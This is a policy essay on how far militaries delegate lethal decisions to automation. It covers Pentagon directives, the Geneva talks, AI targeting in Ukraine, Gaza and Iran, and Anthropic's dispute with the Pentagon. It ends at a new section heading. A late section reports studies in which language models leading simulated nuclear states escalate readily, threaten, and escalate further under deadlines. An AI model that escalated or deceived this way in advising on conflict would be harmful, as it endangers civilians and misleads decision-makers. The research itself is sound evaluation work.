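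Critics and supporters of the 2023 revision largely agreed that it added no major limits. Human Rights Watch (2023) said that it did not radically change the policy and was an inadequate response to the ethical, legal and security risks. Breaking Defense reported that the text had grown from 15 pages to 24 without major new limits, and that experts thought the added flowchart and working group would help developers through the approval process. Rules that help developers get approval may still prevent accidents, but they do not restrain automation.

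The directive does not cover mines, cyber weapons or autonomous systems that are not weapons. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington research centre CSIS, argues that this leaves a gap around the software that combines sensor data, picks targets and assigns drones to them. Such software could soon select and engage targets, as the directive uses those terms, but officials still tend to look for autonomy in the drone or missile. CSIS would apply the directive's definition to any "agent" that can select and engage targets without further human intervention.

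That change would close only part of the gap. Software that proposes a target and waits for an officer's approval would still fall outside the definition, even if the officer approved every target within seconds.

Some evidence suggests that the Pentagon does not always follow its own guidance. *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (Eisner, 2026) describes an October report by the Government Accountability Office, Congress's watchdog. Officials said that weapons and other projects with AI did not always closely follow the department's AI guidelines. The projects surveyed included weapons that recognise targets or see through camouflage. The directive relies on those same guidelines for weapons that use AI, but this is not evidence that anyone fielded an autonomous weapon without approval.

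### Voluntary declarations and the positions of China and Russia

In February 2023 the United States proposed a political declaration on the responsible military use of AI, which nearly 60 states had endorsed by late 2024. The declaration asks them to review new weapons for legality, have senior officials oversee the most consequential uses, train operators to guard against automation bias, and keep the ability to switch off a system that misbehaves. These measures resemble those in the American directive. The declaration is not legally binding and does not ban any weapons, and neither China nor Russia joined it.

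The United States launched the declaration at The Hague in 2023, at the first of three summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM). The United States and China both endorsed that summit's general call for responsible use. In Seoul in 2024, about 60 countries, including the United States but not China, endorsed a more detailed "blueprint for action". In A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries present signed a set of principles, and neither the United States nor China signed.

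Support fell as the texts became more specific, which suggests that the early agreement was shallow. But the United States withdrew after a change of government, and the Trump administration opposed other international texts on military AI around the same time. Its absence from A Coruña may therefore reflect its view of such meetings more than its view of the principles.

China has said since 2018 that it supports a ban on using fully autonomous lethal weapons, but it did not propose a ban on developing them. In a 2022 paper for the Geneva talks, it separated "unacceptable" autonomous weapons from acceptable ones. An unacceptable weapon would be lethal, operate without human control from start to finish, be impossible to stop once started, kill indiscriminately, and be able to learn in ways that went beyond what people expected. Few armies would want a weapon with all five features, and if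 the ban covered only such weapons, a manufacturer could avoid it by adding a way to stop the weapon.

Russia argues that international humanitarian law, which protects civilians and limits how armies fight, already covers autonomous weapons. It has said talks must balance humanitarian concerns against states' defence interests. None of the three governments has accepted a rule that would clearly stop one of its own programmes.

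### The talks in Geneva

States have discussed autonomous weapons for more than ten years under the 1980 Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. The convention is a framework to which members add protocols on particular weapons, such as the ban on blinding lasers. Members adopted the most recent protocol in 2003 (Løvold, 2026, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*).

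On 29 October 2026 a committee of the UN General Assembly passed a resolution urging members of the convention to start negotiations on autonomous weapons. The vote was 163 to five, with nine abstentions. The United States had supported the General Assembly's first resolution on the subject in 2023 but voted against this one, as did Russia, Israel, Belarus and North Korea.

The Assembly can only urge the convention's members to act. In practice the members decide by consensus, so a proposal fails if any one of them formally objects. More than nine-tenths of the states that voted in New York wanted negotiations, but a single opponent in Geneva was enough to prevent them. Deciding by consensus gives military powers a reason to take part, because others cannot outvote them, and a treaty that the main producers of a weapon have accepted is worth more than one they ignore.

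Before the November review conference, states bargained over the timetable for negotiations and whether the outcome should be legally binding. Seven countries from different regions wanted 25 days of negotiations and a draft protocol in 2027. Elmer Schialer, the Peruvian ambassador who was due to chair the relevant committee, proposed 15 days in each of two years, with a draft protocol by 2028. According to Løvold, the United States and Russia preferred open-ended discussions and voluntary guidelines.

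The conference kept Schialer's timetable but not his protocol. Jurist, a legal news service, reports that on 21 November the conference told a group of government experts to draft an "instrument" during 2027 and 2028. States will decide whether to make it binding only after it is drafted. The conference's Swiss president called this a significant step forward. The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted the lack of a clear mandate for a treaty, and the campaign group Stop Killer Robots called the mandate diluted.

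Both reactions are reasonable. Governments will now work on a text, and a detailed text could influence armies even if it is voluntary. But opponents have given up nothing, because they can still block a binding version in 2028.

Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the push for a treaty on autonomous weapons. The Stop Killer Robots campaign gives its own count of the treaty's supporters in *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*, but Jurist describes that count as including states that are only open to negotiating. Supporters argue that the existing laws of war were written for human decisions. Under those laws, an attacker must distinguish soldiers from civilians and weigh the expected harm to civilians against the military advantage. The law does not specify how much of that work a person must do, or who is responsible if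 a machine makes a mistake that nobody foresaw. The Red Cross wants to ban autonomous weapons that target people or behave unpredictably, and to limit where, for how long and against what the others may operate.

The United States has replied that these duties apply whatever weapon an army uses, and that autonomy may help armies meet them. A guided weapon that recognises a tank could kill fewer bystanders than an artillery barrage. American officials also say that voluntary standards can change as the technology does. The point about accuracy is a good argument against a total ban, but most supporters of a treaty now want to ban some autonomous weapons and regulate the rest. Russia's claim that existing law is sufficient is harder to accept, because governments interpret that law so differently that they can't agree on what human control means.

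Supporters could leave the convention and negotiate elsewhere, as the states that banned anti-personnel mines did. A majority could then adopt a treaty without American or Russian consent. That treaty might still create a norm that influenced states outside it, as the mine ban seems to have influenced the United States. But its members would give up weapons that their most dangerous potential enemies kept, and some might later leave, as five states near Russia recently left the mine ban.

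### What drones do in Ukraine

The best-documented autonomous function in Ukraine is terminal guidance. A pilot flies a small drone towards a target by video link and marks the target on the screen. Software then steers the drone through the last stretch, so it can still hit if jamming or a hill cuts the link. Because a person chose the target, the American directive would normally class this as a semi-autonomous weapon and require no senior review. CSIS describes automatic target recognition and navigation aids as already routine for Ukrainian forces.

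The military value is large. Kateryna Bondar, who co-wrote the CSIS paper, estimated in 2025 that autonomous navigation raised the share of drones that hit their targets from 10–20% to 70–80%. At the midpoints of those ranges, 100 hits would require about 670 drones without the software and about 130 with it. The estimate does not come from a controlled trial, and manufacturers have an interest in such figures. But an army would find even a much smaller improvement hard to give up.

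The need for labour adds to the pressure to automate. CSIS reports that drones carry out roughly 80% of strike missions on both sides, and that one attack by a small piloted drone typically takes three to six people. A country short of soldiers would gain a great deal if one person could direct many drones.

Evidence that either side uses weapons that find and choose their own targets is much weaker. Ukrainian military intelligence has examined a Russian drone called the V2U and says it can search for and select targets by itself. A CSIS paper says that nobody has fielded true autonomy from start to finish and that Russia has come closest with the V2U, but later says Russia is "already fielding fully autonomous systems". The first statement is more cautious and better fits what outsiders can establish. A captured drone's computer can show what the drone was able to do, but not whether it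 chose the target on a particular flight.

A UN panel reported in 2021 that forces in Libya had used the Turkish-made Kargu-2, a drone that could attack without a data link to its operator. The panel had not shown that the drone was operating autonomously when it attacked, or that it had killed anyone, but many news stories called this the first autonomous killing.

### AI target selection in Gaza and Iran

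Israel's armed forces have said publicly that they use a system called the Gospel to help produce targets quickly. The role of a second system, Lavender, is disputed. In April 2024 the Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham reported in +972 Magazine that Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians in Gaza as suspected militants. He based the report on interviews with six intelligence officers. Some of them said they spent about 20 seconds on each name before approving an attack, mainly to check that the person was male. They also said the army knew from a sample that about 10% of the identifications were wrong.

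If those figures are right, one officer could have approved the whole list in just over 200 hours, and about 3,700 people were on it by mistake. A person would have approved each name, but 20 seconds is not enough to check why a system has linked someone to an armed group, so the army would have delegated much of the decision in the sense used here.

The Israeli military denied that it used AI to identify militants. It described Lavender as a database for comparing intelligence sources and said that analysts had to examine each target independently. The officers were anonymous and outsiders cannot check the records, but several gave similar, detailed accounts that reflected badly on their own work, which makes the accounts more credible than a single leak. The accounts are better evidence of how some units worked early in the war than of army policy throughout it.

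In the war with Iran that began on 28 February 2026, American commanders acknowledged using AI. Admiral Brad Cooper, who led the campaign, said that the tools sifted data in seconds and that people would always make the final decision on what to strike. The *Washington Post* reported that the Maven Smart System, which includes Anthropic's AI model Claude, had suggested hundreds of targets with coordinates and ranked them by importance. American forces hit about 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours.

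Cooper's statement and the newspaper's report could both be accurate. One person approving a thousand targets in 24 hours would average one every 86 seconds, but in practice many officers would share the work and planners would have prepared many of the targets beforehand. Neither source shows how long anyone spent on a target or how often an officer rejected one, and those figures would be much better evidence of human control than an assurance that a person decides.

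A strike on a girls' school in Minab on the first day shows why the quality of the check matters. Iranian officials said it killed more than 160 people. The *New York Times* later reported that a preliminary American inquiry had traced the mistake to outdated target data. The report did not establish that AI helped choose the building. But an officer who approves targets quickly is less likely to notice outdated data, whether it came from a person or a machine.

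### The order of June 2026 and the new command

President Trump signed a memorandum on 5 June 2026 directing security agencies to adopt AI faster. The White House's *Artificial Intelligence in the National Security Enterprise* (2026) cites competition as a reason, stating that rivals use autonomous technology "with little regard for appropriate human oversight". The memorandum offers no evidence for this claim, but as in the earlier model, believing that a rival has delegated decisions to machines can lead a government to do the same, even if the belief is wrong.

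The memorandum gave the Pentagon 90 days to update Directive 3000.09 and requires a review every year after that. The updated directive must respect the chain of command and fit the policy of faster adoption. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* describes the directive as the centre of an argument in Washington over whether the government has adequate safeguards for using AI in bombing. The memorandum also calls for AI that people can monitor and correct, but it rescinds President Biden's 2024 AI memorandum and the accompanying guidance, which had listed forbidden uses of AI. The Council on Foreign Relations also notes that it revoked certain Biden-era restrictions.

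On 30 September the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, announced an Autonomous Warfare Command under a four-star officer, the highest rank in peacetime. *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that the command is meant to fix a buying system that cannot keep up with technological change. *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss ‘generational change’ of Autonomous Warfare Command* (Myers and Tucker, 2026) reports that each armed service will set up its own component of the command.

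The Pentagon's planned Autonomous Warfare Command does not exist yet. A memo of 30 November, obtained by Vincent (2026) for *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, sets a target of 1 October 2027 for it to begin work. The Pentagon plans to send Trump its choice of commander by 7 January. A new command of this type needs authority from Congress, but according to the memo, the secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary" if legislation does not come.

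Its name suggests more delegation to machines than its stated mission does. The memo refers to "scalable, cost-effective unmanned capabilities", but a drone can be unmanned and still have a remote pilot who makes every decision. Keeping crews out of danger is reason enough to want such drones. CSIS points out that when the United States lost an F-15E over Iran in April, it used 155 aircraft to rescue the crew of two.

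Even so, the command could make later restraint harder. Legro argued that armies neglected poison gas because it had no place in their established ways of fighting, but autonomous warfare is gaining such a place. The memo orders the services to create career fields for robotics, and the Pentagon asked for about $54 billion in fiscal year 2027 for its existing autonomous warfare group, which had started with $225 million. Officers whose promotions depend on such systems will have a reason to oppose limits on them.

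### The Senate committee's rules

The draft defence act that the Senate Armed Services Committee finished in June would put the review process in the Pentagon's directive into law, so that the Pentagon could not drop it by rewriting the directive. According to the Arms Control Association, the act would also add detail to the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment". Systems would have to let operators supervise them, intervene and take manual control, and would have to record how they selected targets. The Pentagon would log failures and near misses in a central repository.

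This is stricter than the directive, which permits weapons that nobody supervises after launch. It could also conflict with the main military reason for autonomy, which is to let weapons keep working when their radio link fails. An operator cannot supervise a drone without that link, so a literal reading would rule out some of the weapons that armies most want. The bill's wording is general enough to allow a looser reading, which might count a time limit or a boundary set before launch as supervision.

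The committee's draft urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of autonomous weapons and military AI, and would create a command for robotics and autonomous systems. It would also rely on the Pentagon's testing office to make sure that weapons work against a real enemy, though the administration proposed that same year to cut the office's budget by two thirds.

By July both chambers had produced versions of the bill. In *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA*, Field (2026) sees both versions as partly an effort to check the Pentagon's power over policy after a year of public disagreements. The final text was still open on 22 October, when the Center for American Progress, in *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI*, urged legislators to include robust safeguards.

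### Anthropic's refusal

The other domestic attempt to limit military AI came from a supplier, Anthropic. In January 2026 Hegseth ordered that contracts let the Pentagon put AI models to "any lawful use". Anthropic, whose Claude models the Pentagon was already using on classified networks, refused to remove the terms that barred the government from using Claude in fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans.

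Anthropic objected to surveillance on principle, but its objection to autonomous weapons was partly about performance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that such weapons might prove critical to national defence but that current models were not reliable enough to run them. That objection would weaken as the models improved, so by the test used for Patriot it is closer to delay than to restraint.

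Pentagon officials replied that they had no plans for either use, and that a private company should not decide which lawful operations the armed forces may carry out. The second argument is serious, because voters can remove a president but not a company's directors. It is weaker where the law sets few limits, and the United States has no general legal ban on autonomous weapons.

On 27 February Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, giving some up to six months to switch. Hegseth declared the company a "supply chain risk", a label meant for suppliers that an enemy might use for sabotage. Officials had threatened to use the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law, to force the company to cooperate. The Arms Control Association calls the Pentagon's actions unprecedented.

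Anthropic sued in two courts. On 26 March Judge Rita Lin, in San Francisco, temporarily blocked the measures before her, finding that the government had probably punished the company for its public criticism. On 8 April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a designation made under a different statute while it considered the case. Both disputes were about the penalties, and Lin accepted that the Pentagon was free to stop using Claude, so even a complete victory for the company would not oblige the government to accept Anthropic's limits.

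Rival suppliers agreed to terms quickly. Elon Musk's xAI accepted "all lawful use". OpenAI announced a deal on the day Trump issued his order, and said it kept limits similar to Anthropic's. But its published wording bars its models from independently directing autonomous weapons only where law, regulation or department policy requires human control. Directive 3000.09 does not generally require such control, and the Pentagon can rewrite it. In May the Pentagon announced further agreements with companies including Google, Microsoft and Amazon for its classified networks.

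### Whether a supplier can restrain a state

A supplier's refusal can stop a state only if the state cannot easily buy the same thing elsewhere. Suppose each capable company has a 70% chance of refusing, independently of the others. With four possible suppliers, all of them would refuse only 24% of the time, and with eight, only 6%. In practice the companies' decisions are linked, which mostly makes a united refusal less likely, because a company that expects a rival to take the contract gains little by turning it down. Pressure from employees could make a united refusal more likely if it spread across the industry.

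Google's withdrawal from Project Maven kept its engineers off the project for some years but did not stop it. In 2018 the company decided not to renew its contract after thousands of employees objected. Other companies took over the work, with Palantir building the Maven Smart System, and in March 2026 the Pentagon made that system a permanent programme. In 2025 Google dropped its pledge not to develop AI for weapons.

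Switching suppliers takes time, which gives a supplier some temporary power. American forces reportedly kept using Claude in Iran after Trump ordered agencies to drop it. The June memorandum is meant to remove this power. It directs agencies to bring in advanced models from several vendors and ensure that no company can disable a system or block its use. It also directs them to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the policy, though agencies can grant exceptions of up to a year. CSIS would go further and have the military own the software that coordinates its drones, so that a chief executive's decision could not affect it.

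A supplier's refusal can still matter if it leads Congress to act, because a law would bind the Pentagon whichever company it bought from. The dispute turned a contract clause into a national argument, and by June several members of Congress had introduced bills on autonomous weapons and military AI. Some of that material went into the Senate committee's draft. It is hard to say how much the company's refusal contributed, because there were other causes, including the war with Iran.

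A supplier in a smaller country might have more influence, because its government may have only one domestic source and may distrust foreign ones. If a state depends on American models, the US government's terms could also limit what it can automate. A single company is least able to restrain the United States and China, the two states whose restraint matters most to each other, because each has several companies able to build advanced models.

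## Survey experiments and war games

Governments' promises and purchases in ordinary times are a poor guide to how their leaders would act in a crisis involving automated weapons. Few such crises have happened, so researchers use hypothetical ones. In a survey experiment, they randomly give people different versions of a story and compare their answers. In a war game, players spend hours making decisions as the leaders of a country. Some researchers now give those roles to large language models, the type of AI behind chatbots.

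Most of these studies test what a state's choice to automate its forces would depend on, such as whether automated threats frighten a rival, whether voters object to autonomous weapons and whether officers check a machine's output. Researchers rarely ask participants whether they would automate their own forces.

### Automated nuclear threats

Schelling's reasoning implies that a nuclear threat is easier to believe if no leader can call it off. Schwartz and Horowitz tested this in Britain, which has its own nuclear weapons and leads NATO's force in Estonia. Their scenario is set in 2030, after Russia has invaded Estonia. Vladimir Putin warns NATO not to use missiles or strike aircraft against the Russian forces there.

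Everyone first read a vague version of the warning, in which Putin did not mention nuclear weapons. They then read an explicit one, in which Russia would respond to such an attack by firing at least one nuclear weapon at targets in Britain or elsewhere in Europe. People kept control of the launch in one form of this threat, while in the other an AI system would launch automatically once Russian radars and satellites detected NATO's missiles or aircraft. In the story, British and American intelligence agencies had confirmed that the threat was in force.

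Schwartz and Horowitz ran the experiment with 800 members of the public in September 2023, about 1,060 in February 2024 and 117 members of parliament in October 2024. The first version included a sentence stressing that a computer, rather than Putin, would make the final decision. They dropped it from the later versions because someone might be able to override a real system. They showed each member of the public one of the two explicit threats, but showed the MPs both, in random order, to get more information from a small sample.

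Explicit threats were clearly more effective than the vague one. In the first study, 35% of people thought Russia would probably use a nuclear weapon if NATO defied the vague warning, compared with 56% after an explicit threat. Support for defying Putin fell from 54% to 45%. Automation had less consistent effects. The table compares the automated threat with the explicit threat that people controlled.

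| Who answered | Belief that Russia would carry out the threat | Support for defying it | Belief that Russia would launch by mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| 800 members of the public | 12 points higher | Lower | 13 points higher |
| About 1,060 members of the public | Higher | No significant difference | Higher |
| 117 MPs | No significant difference | About 9 points lower | No significant difference |

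The MPs' answers do not fit the theory well. On average, the MPs put the chance of a Russian nuclear attack at 38.5% if people controlled the launch and 39.1% if a machine did, yet they were less willing to defy the machine. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the MPs may have felt less sure of their estimates because nobody can bargain with a computer, or may have thought that voters would more readily forgive them for backing down in such an unusual situation. The study did not test either explanation.

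The result for MPs is also statistically fragile. On a seven-point scale of opposition to defying Putin, automation moved the average by 0.18 points, and chance would produce a difference this large about 4% of the time. When a study compares three separate outcomes, there is roughly a one in seven chance that at least one will pass the usual 5% test by luck. The result was stronger when Schwartz and Horowitz reduced the scale to a yes or no answer, so the effect may well be real, but the evidence is thin.

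Nuclear threats also provoked a backlash. In the first study, explicit threats made people see Russia as more dangerous and made them more willing to increase defence spending significantly and less willing to give up Britain's nuclear weapons. Automating the threat did not add significantly to these reactions, perhaps because they were already strong. Schwartz and Horowitz point out that higher military spending takes years to have an effect, while the benefit of a frightening threat is immediate. A leader in a crisis may care only about that benefit.

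A government that has already decided to make an explicit nuclear threat might therefore gain something by automating it, with little further political damage. But the gain looks modest, because about two thirds of the MPs' total shift on the seven-point scale came from making the threat explicit, which a government can do without automation. The story also stated as fact that the system was switched on, whereas a real government's rival might suspect a bluff or a hidden override.

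The study is better evidence about the targets of a threat than about the leaders who might make one. Those leaders would have to accept the risk of their own machine starting a nuclear war.

### Opposition to autonomous weapons

Voters could deter a government from using an automated weapon even when it offered an advantage. Ipsos polls conducted for campaigners in 2018 and 2020 found that about six in ten people across more than two dozen countries opposed using autonomous weapons in war.

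Polls about autonomous weapons in general leave out the circumstances in which a government would want them. Michael Horowitz included those circumstances in survey experiments on Americans, reported in *Public opinion and the politics of the killer robots debate* (2016). Respondents were significantly more supportive of developing autonomous weapons if they read that other countries or armed groups were developing them. They were also much more willing to use the weapons if this would protect American troops.

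Ondřej Rosendorf, Michal Smetana and Marek Vranka later examined why Americans object to autonomous weapons. They found in *Algorithmic Aversion?* (2024) that attitudes depended heavily on whether people thought these weapons made more mistakes than weapons under human control. They found only limited evidence that people objected out of concern for human dignity.

Public opposition is therefore likely to weaken when the pressure to automate is strongest. A government that wanted autonomous weapons could tell voters that a rival already had them, that they would save soldiers' lives and that they made fewer errors. But the finding about rivals also suggests that voters might support an agreement that bound the rival too. Many seem to have the preferences of a player in the assurance game.

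Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, cite surveys in which some military respondents trusted AI in principle but were conservative about how armies should use and supervise it. Officers with such views could slow automation from within, much as the German army's lack of interest in gas slowed preparations for chemical warfare before the Second World War.

### Whether people check the machine

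Experiments can also test how readily people defer to a machine's advice. For *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023), the largest such experiment in a military setting, Horowitz and Kahn asked 1,000 adults in each of nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia, to identify aircraft. Each person gave an answer, received advice from either an algorithm or a human analyst, and could then change the answer.

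How people used the advice depended on what they already knew about AI. Those with the least experience leaned slightly towards algorithm aversion, rejecting a machine's advice even when there is good reason to trust it. People who knew a little were the most prone to automation bias, which levelled off among those who knew the most. Their use of the advice also depended on how difficult the task was and how much testing or training the adviser had supposedly had.

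If military personnel fell into the middle group, basic training in AI could make them worse supervisors than no training at all. Kahn and her co-authors therefore gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 members of the public of similar age and education. The cadets judged better when to trust the algorithm. This is encouraging, but 293 of the 529 cadets invited did not complete the survey, and those who did may have been more conscientious. West Point also selects its students carefully, so their training may not explain the difference. The survey, which typically took 12 minutes, also put the cadets under less pressure than the Patriot crew in Kuwait, who had one minute to decide whether a missile was about to kill them.

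The experiment in *Black Box Warfare* came closer to real conditions by testing a detailed replica of a military AI targeting system on 2,015 Israeli military personnel. According to the paper's summary, quoted in security specialist Schneier's post *AI for Military Support* (2026), the experiment found strong evidence of algorithm aversion, particularly when an attack could cause a lot of collateral damage. The personnel were less averse if the system explained its proposals.

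This finding seems to conflict with the accounts of the Israeli officers who told +972 Magazine that they had approved targets in about 20 seconds each. Both could be true, because a person who knows that researchers are studying their judgement may take more care than an officer with hundreds of names to get through. Commanders in a war also set the pace and decide how much risk to civilians they will accept. Still, the experiment is evidence against the idea that soldiers inevitably defer to machines.

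Distrust of automated systems can also be deadly. In 1988 the American warship *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people on board. Kahn and colleagues describe this as a case of algorithm aversion, because the crew rejected correct information from the ship's combat system. Both sides of the debate over automation can cite a real danger, supporters from the *Vincennes* and opponents from Patriot.

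More accurate machines will not necessarily make human oversight easier. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) reviews earlier research which found that people made more automation-bias errors with a system that was always highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varied. People who rarely catch a mistake stop looking for one. The paper argues from accidents with cars, airliners and air defences that training, design and procedures can all reduce the problem. A government that took human control seriously would therefore have to pay for more than an approval button. It might also have to accept slower decisions, which are a disadvantage when competing with a rival.

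### War games with human players

In *Hacking Nuclear Stability*, players came closer to choosing for themselves whether to automate. Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer (2023) divided 580 players into 115 teams, each acting as the cabinet of a nuclear-armed state. In one scenario, a neighbour of equal strength stirs up an uprising in a disputed region. In a second, more dangerous scenario, the neighbour invades and considers using nuclear weapons first.

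The researchers varied only the cyber weapons. Some teams had a cyber weapon that would probably stop the enemy from launching its nuclear weapons for a time. Others learned that the enemy had such a weapon against them. A third group of teams were in both situations, and a fourth were in neither.

No team used nuclear weapons in the first scenario, and 9% did in the second. Every team that used them had a cyber weapon. Among teams with a cyber weapon, 21% of those that were not themselves vulnerable used nuclear weapons, compared with 11% of those that were. In the first scenario, about 60% of players whose teams were vulnerable and had no cyber weapon said the vulnerability made them more restrained about nuclear use.

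But fear also led many vulnerable teams to make sure they could still retaliate by giving launch authority to junior commanders or machines. One planned to publicise "dead hand orders" to deter the enemy from striking first. Another would have cut the enemy's nuclear communications and announced that its own nuclear sites could launch automatically if the enemy used nuclear weapons or the team's country lost the war. That plan goes well beyond Perimeter, which kept officers in the bunker and waited for signs of a nuclear attack.

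This is the most direct experimental evidence that the fear of losing communications can lead people to automate. But the players did not face the consequences of their plans, since no opponent reacted and no machine misfired. The researchers also made the cyber weapon more powerful than a real one would probably be, to study the worst case. Only about 16% of the players said they had nuclear expertise.

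Schneider and colleagues recommend networks with more routes between commanders and weapons, so that no single attack can sever the connection. The main aim is to make attackers less confident. Such networks would also remove much of the reason to automate, and a government could build them without trusting its rival or reaching an agreement with it.

*Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), by the American research organisation RAND, describes a war game involving conventional forces with AI and autonomous systems. Players signalled resolve by changing how much autonomy their systems had. The speed of the systems then led to unintended escalation. RAND's researchers also concluded that machines would probably be worse than people at understanding signals, especially an opponent's attempts to calm a crisis.

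Players in both games treated giving up control as a message to the enemy, as Schelling would have expected. In RAND's game the same choice also made the crisis harder to control. But RAND called its work exploratory, and one game can show that an outcome is possible but not how often it would happen.

Randomised crisis games give some reason to doubt that a rival's use of AI has much effect on strategy. CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* describes games played in early 2023 by people with at least ten years of experience in national security. The researchers varied what players knew about how far a rival great power had adopted AI, and saw no observable effect on the players' strategies. Experienced officials may care more about what an enemy's forces can do than about the software behind them. However, the games concerned AI adoption across a whole government, so they do not show that officials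 would ignore a rival's decision to automate its nuclear launches.

The choice between a survey and a game can affect the result. *Evidence of the unthinkable* compares the two methods on a related question, whether nuclear weapons tailored to particular uses make escalation more likely. They appeared to in a survey experiment, but the effect was smaller in a war game. Survey respondents react immediately to one isolated change, while players in a game have many other things to think about. The British study of automated threats may therefore overstate how much automation would matter to a cabinet in a crisis.

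### Language models as leaders

*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) began the current line of research. In it, five language models each ran a world of eight imaginary countries. All five escalated in ways that were hard to predict, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons.

Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, used newer models and a more elaborate game. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash led rival nuclear powers in 21 games totaling 329 turns. On each turn, both models assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's move, announced their intended move and then secretly chose an action at the same time. The actions ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war.

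At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for the battlefield, in 95% of the games. All-out nuclear war occurred three times. The models never chose any of the eight options that involved a concession. After a model threatened or carried out a nuclear attack, its opponent de-escalated only 25% of the time.

GPT-5.2 appeared to behave very differently under a deadline. Without one, it lost all four of its matches against other models and rarely used nuclear weapons. With a deadline, it used nuclear weapons in every match and won six of eight. Its median peak on Payne's scale, which runs up to 1,000 for all-out nuclear war, rose from 175 to 900. An official who had tested the model only in open-ended crises would have missed how far it escalated under time pressure.

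The deadline may not be the whole explanation, because the games with deadlines also had different stories, some of which threatened the survival of the model's government. Payne acknowledges that the design cannot fully separate the effect of the deadline from that of the story. With only 21 games, a few unusual ones could also change the percentages considerably.

League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, question whether the models cause escalation at all. The two analysts, who work at an American nuclear weapons laboratory, ran a game in which AI players led two hostile nuclear states. The players avoided war, and avoided it again after one side received more tactical nuclear weapons. Nuclear war broke out only when the analysts told that side to settle the dispute on its own terms.

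League and Dawson also let players describe moves in their own words, whereas Payne offered a menu. They ran each version only a few times and say they cannot tell which difference mattered. Their result is still a useful warning. If a model escalates because someone told it to win, the danger lies partly in the instructions, and a real military would also give its software goals.

A much larger test found far less nuclear use. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) put 151 scenarios to eight models, including GPT-5.2. The prompts varied which real country the model was advising and added sentences that raised the stakes. Each model answered every prompt five times, for about 380,000 responses in all. In the crisis scenarios, models could choose not to escalate, or to threaten or use conventional or nuclear force.

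The models threatened or used nuclear weapons in 8% to 23% of their responses. The lowest rate was ERNIE's and the highest was GLM's, both Chinese models. Nearly all of these responses were threats, and no model used nuclear weapons in 2% or more of its responses.

Part of the gap between this figure and Payne's 95% arises because Payne counted whole games rather than single decisions. An average game had two players and lasted about 16 turns, or about 32 decisions. If each decision carried an independent 2% chance of nuclear use, about 48% of games would include at least one nuclear attack. The rest presumably comes from the design, since models in Payne's game had an opponent that could threaten and deceive them, while those in the benchmark answered a single question and faced no consequences.

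The benchmark tested sentences warning that the country's survival was at stake and mentioning a strategic nuclear strike as a possible response, but it did not test deadlines. These sentences significantly increased nuclear choices for three of the eight models, by between 4 and 8 percentage points. The country being advised had a larger effect. Across all the models, the rate of nuclear choices was 31% when they advised North Korea and about 10% when they advised the United States. Some of this difference may reflect those states' actual policies, so it is not necessarily a bias.

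The models were also inconsistent. When a model was given the same crisis prompt five times, all five answers agreed only 43% of the time. For 24% of the prompts, a model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. A staff officer who asked once would not know whether the software would give the same advice again.

In another part of the benchmark, Jensen and colleagues asked the models whether a state should cooperate with agreements to limit nuclear weapons or their spread. GLM and Gemini recommended refusing about 70% of the time. This may reflect the question more than the models, which could only choose between cooperating and refusing. In a small follow-up, the researchers let models propose an alternative. The models did so in 14 of 24 cases, each time proposing cooperation with conditions.

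None of these simulations can show how human leaders would behave. They are better evidence of the advice leaders might receive, but only from particular models given particular instructions. In the game that Schneider and her co-authors ran with human players, most teams avoided nuclear weapons even after an invasion. Payne's models used them readily, but the two games differed in too many ways for a fair comparison.

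### Whether leaders would hold back or wait

Evidence that models escalate is an objection to their performance, like the one the US Army set aside when it needed Patriot's automatic mode. A government that rejects today's models as too aggressive or inconsistent might accept the next ones, rewrite the instructions or switch supplier. The benchmark shows which models chose nuclear options least often and which were most consistent. Gemini was the most consistent in a crisis, but it also chose nuclear use most often.

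Payne's rules allowed a side to win through nuclear strikes, an outcome few populations would regard as a victory. Under those rules, GPT-5.2 lost when it was restrained, and Claude won all six of its open-ended matches against other models by escalating further than its opponents expected. A general could wrongly conclude from these results that a cautious model is a liability and push for less restrained ones.

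A stronger reason to hold back is that there is no data from a real nuclear war to compare a model's advice with. League and Dawson point out that running the same model many times would measure its tendencies precisely but not show whether they were sound. Newer models do not solve this problem. Leaders could still decide that human judgement is no better tested and use the software anyway.

Waiting for better models could also lead to delegation without any formal decision, if people checked the software less as it improved. Perry World House's *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* argues that the main danger of military AI is this kind of over-reliance, rather than the technology itself.

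Accidents are a reason for restraint however good a model's judgement is. Payne's game occasionally replaced a model's choice with a more violent one, to represent a technical failure or an unauthorised act, and the opponent could not tell that it was a mistake. This happened at least once in 86% of the games. Both of GPT-5.2's all-out nuclear wars began this way, after it had chosen something less extreme. But the risk of accidents will only persuade leaders who believe that automation makes them more likely. The British public believed this, while the MPs saw no significant difference.

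## Whether a rule on human control could be checked

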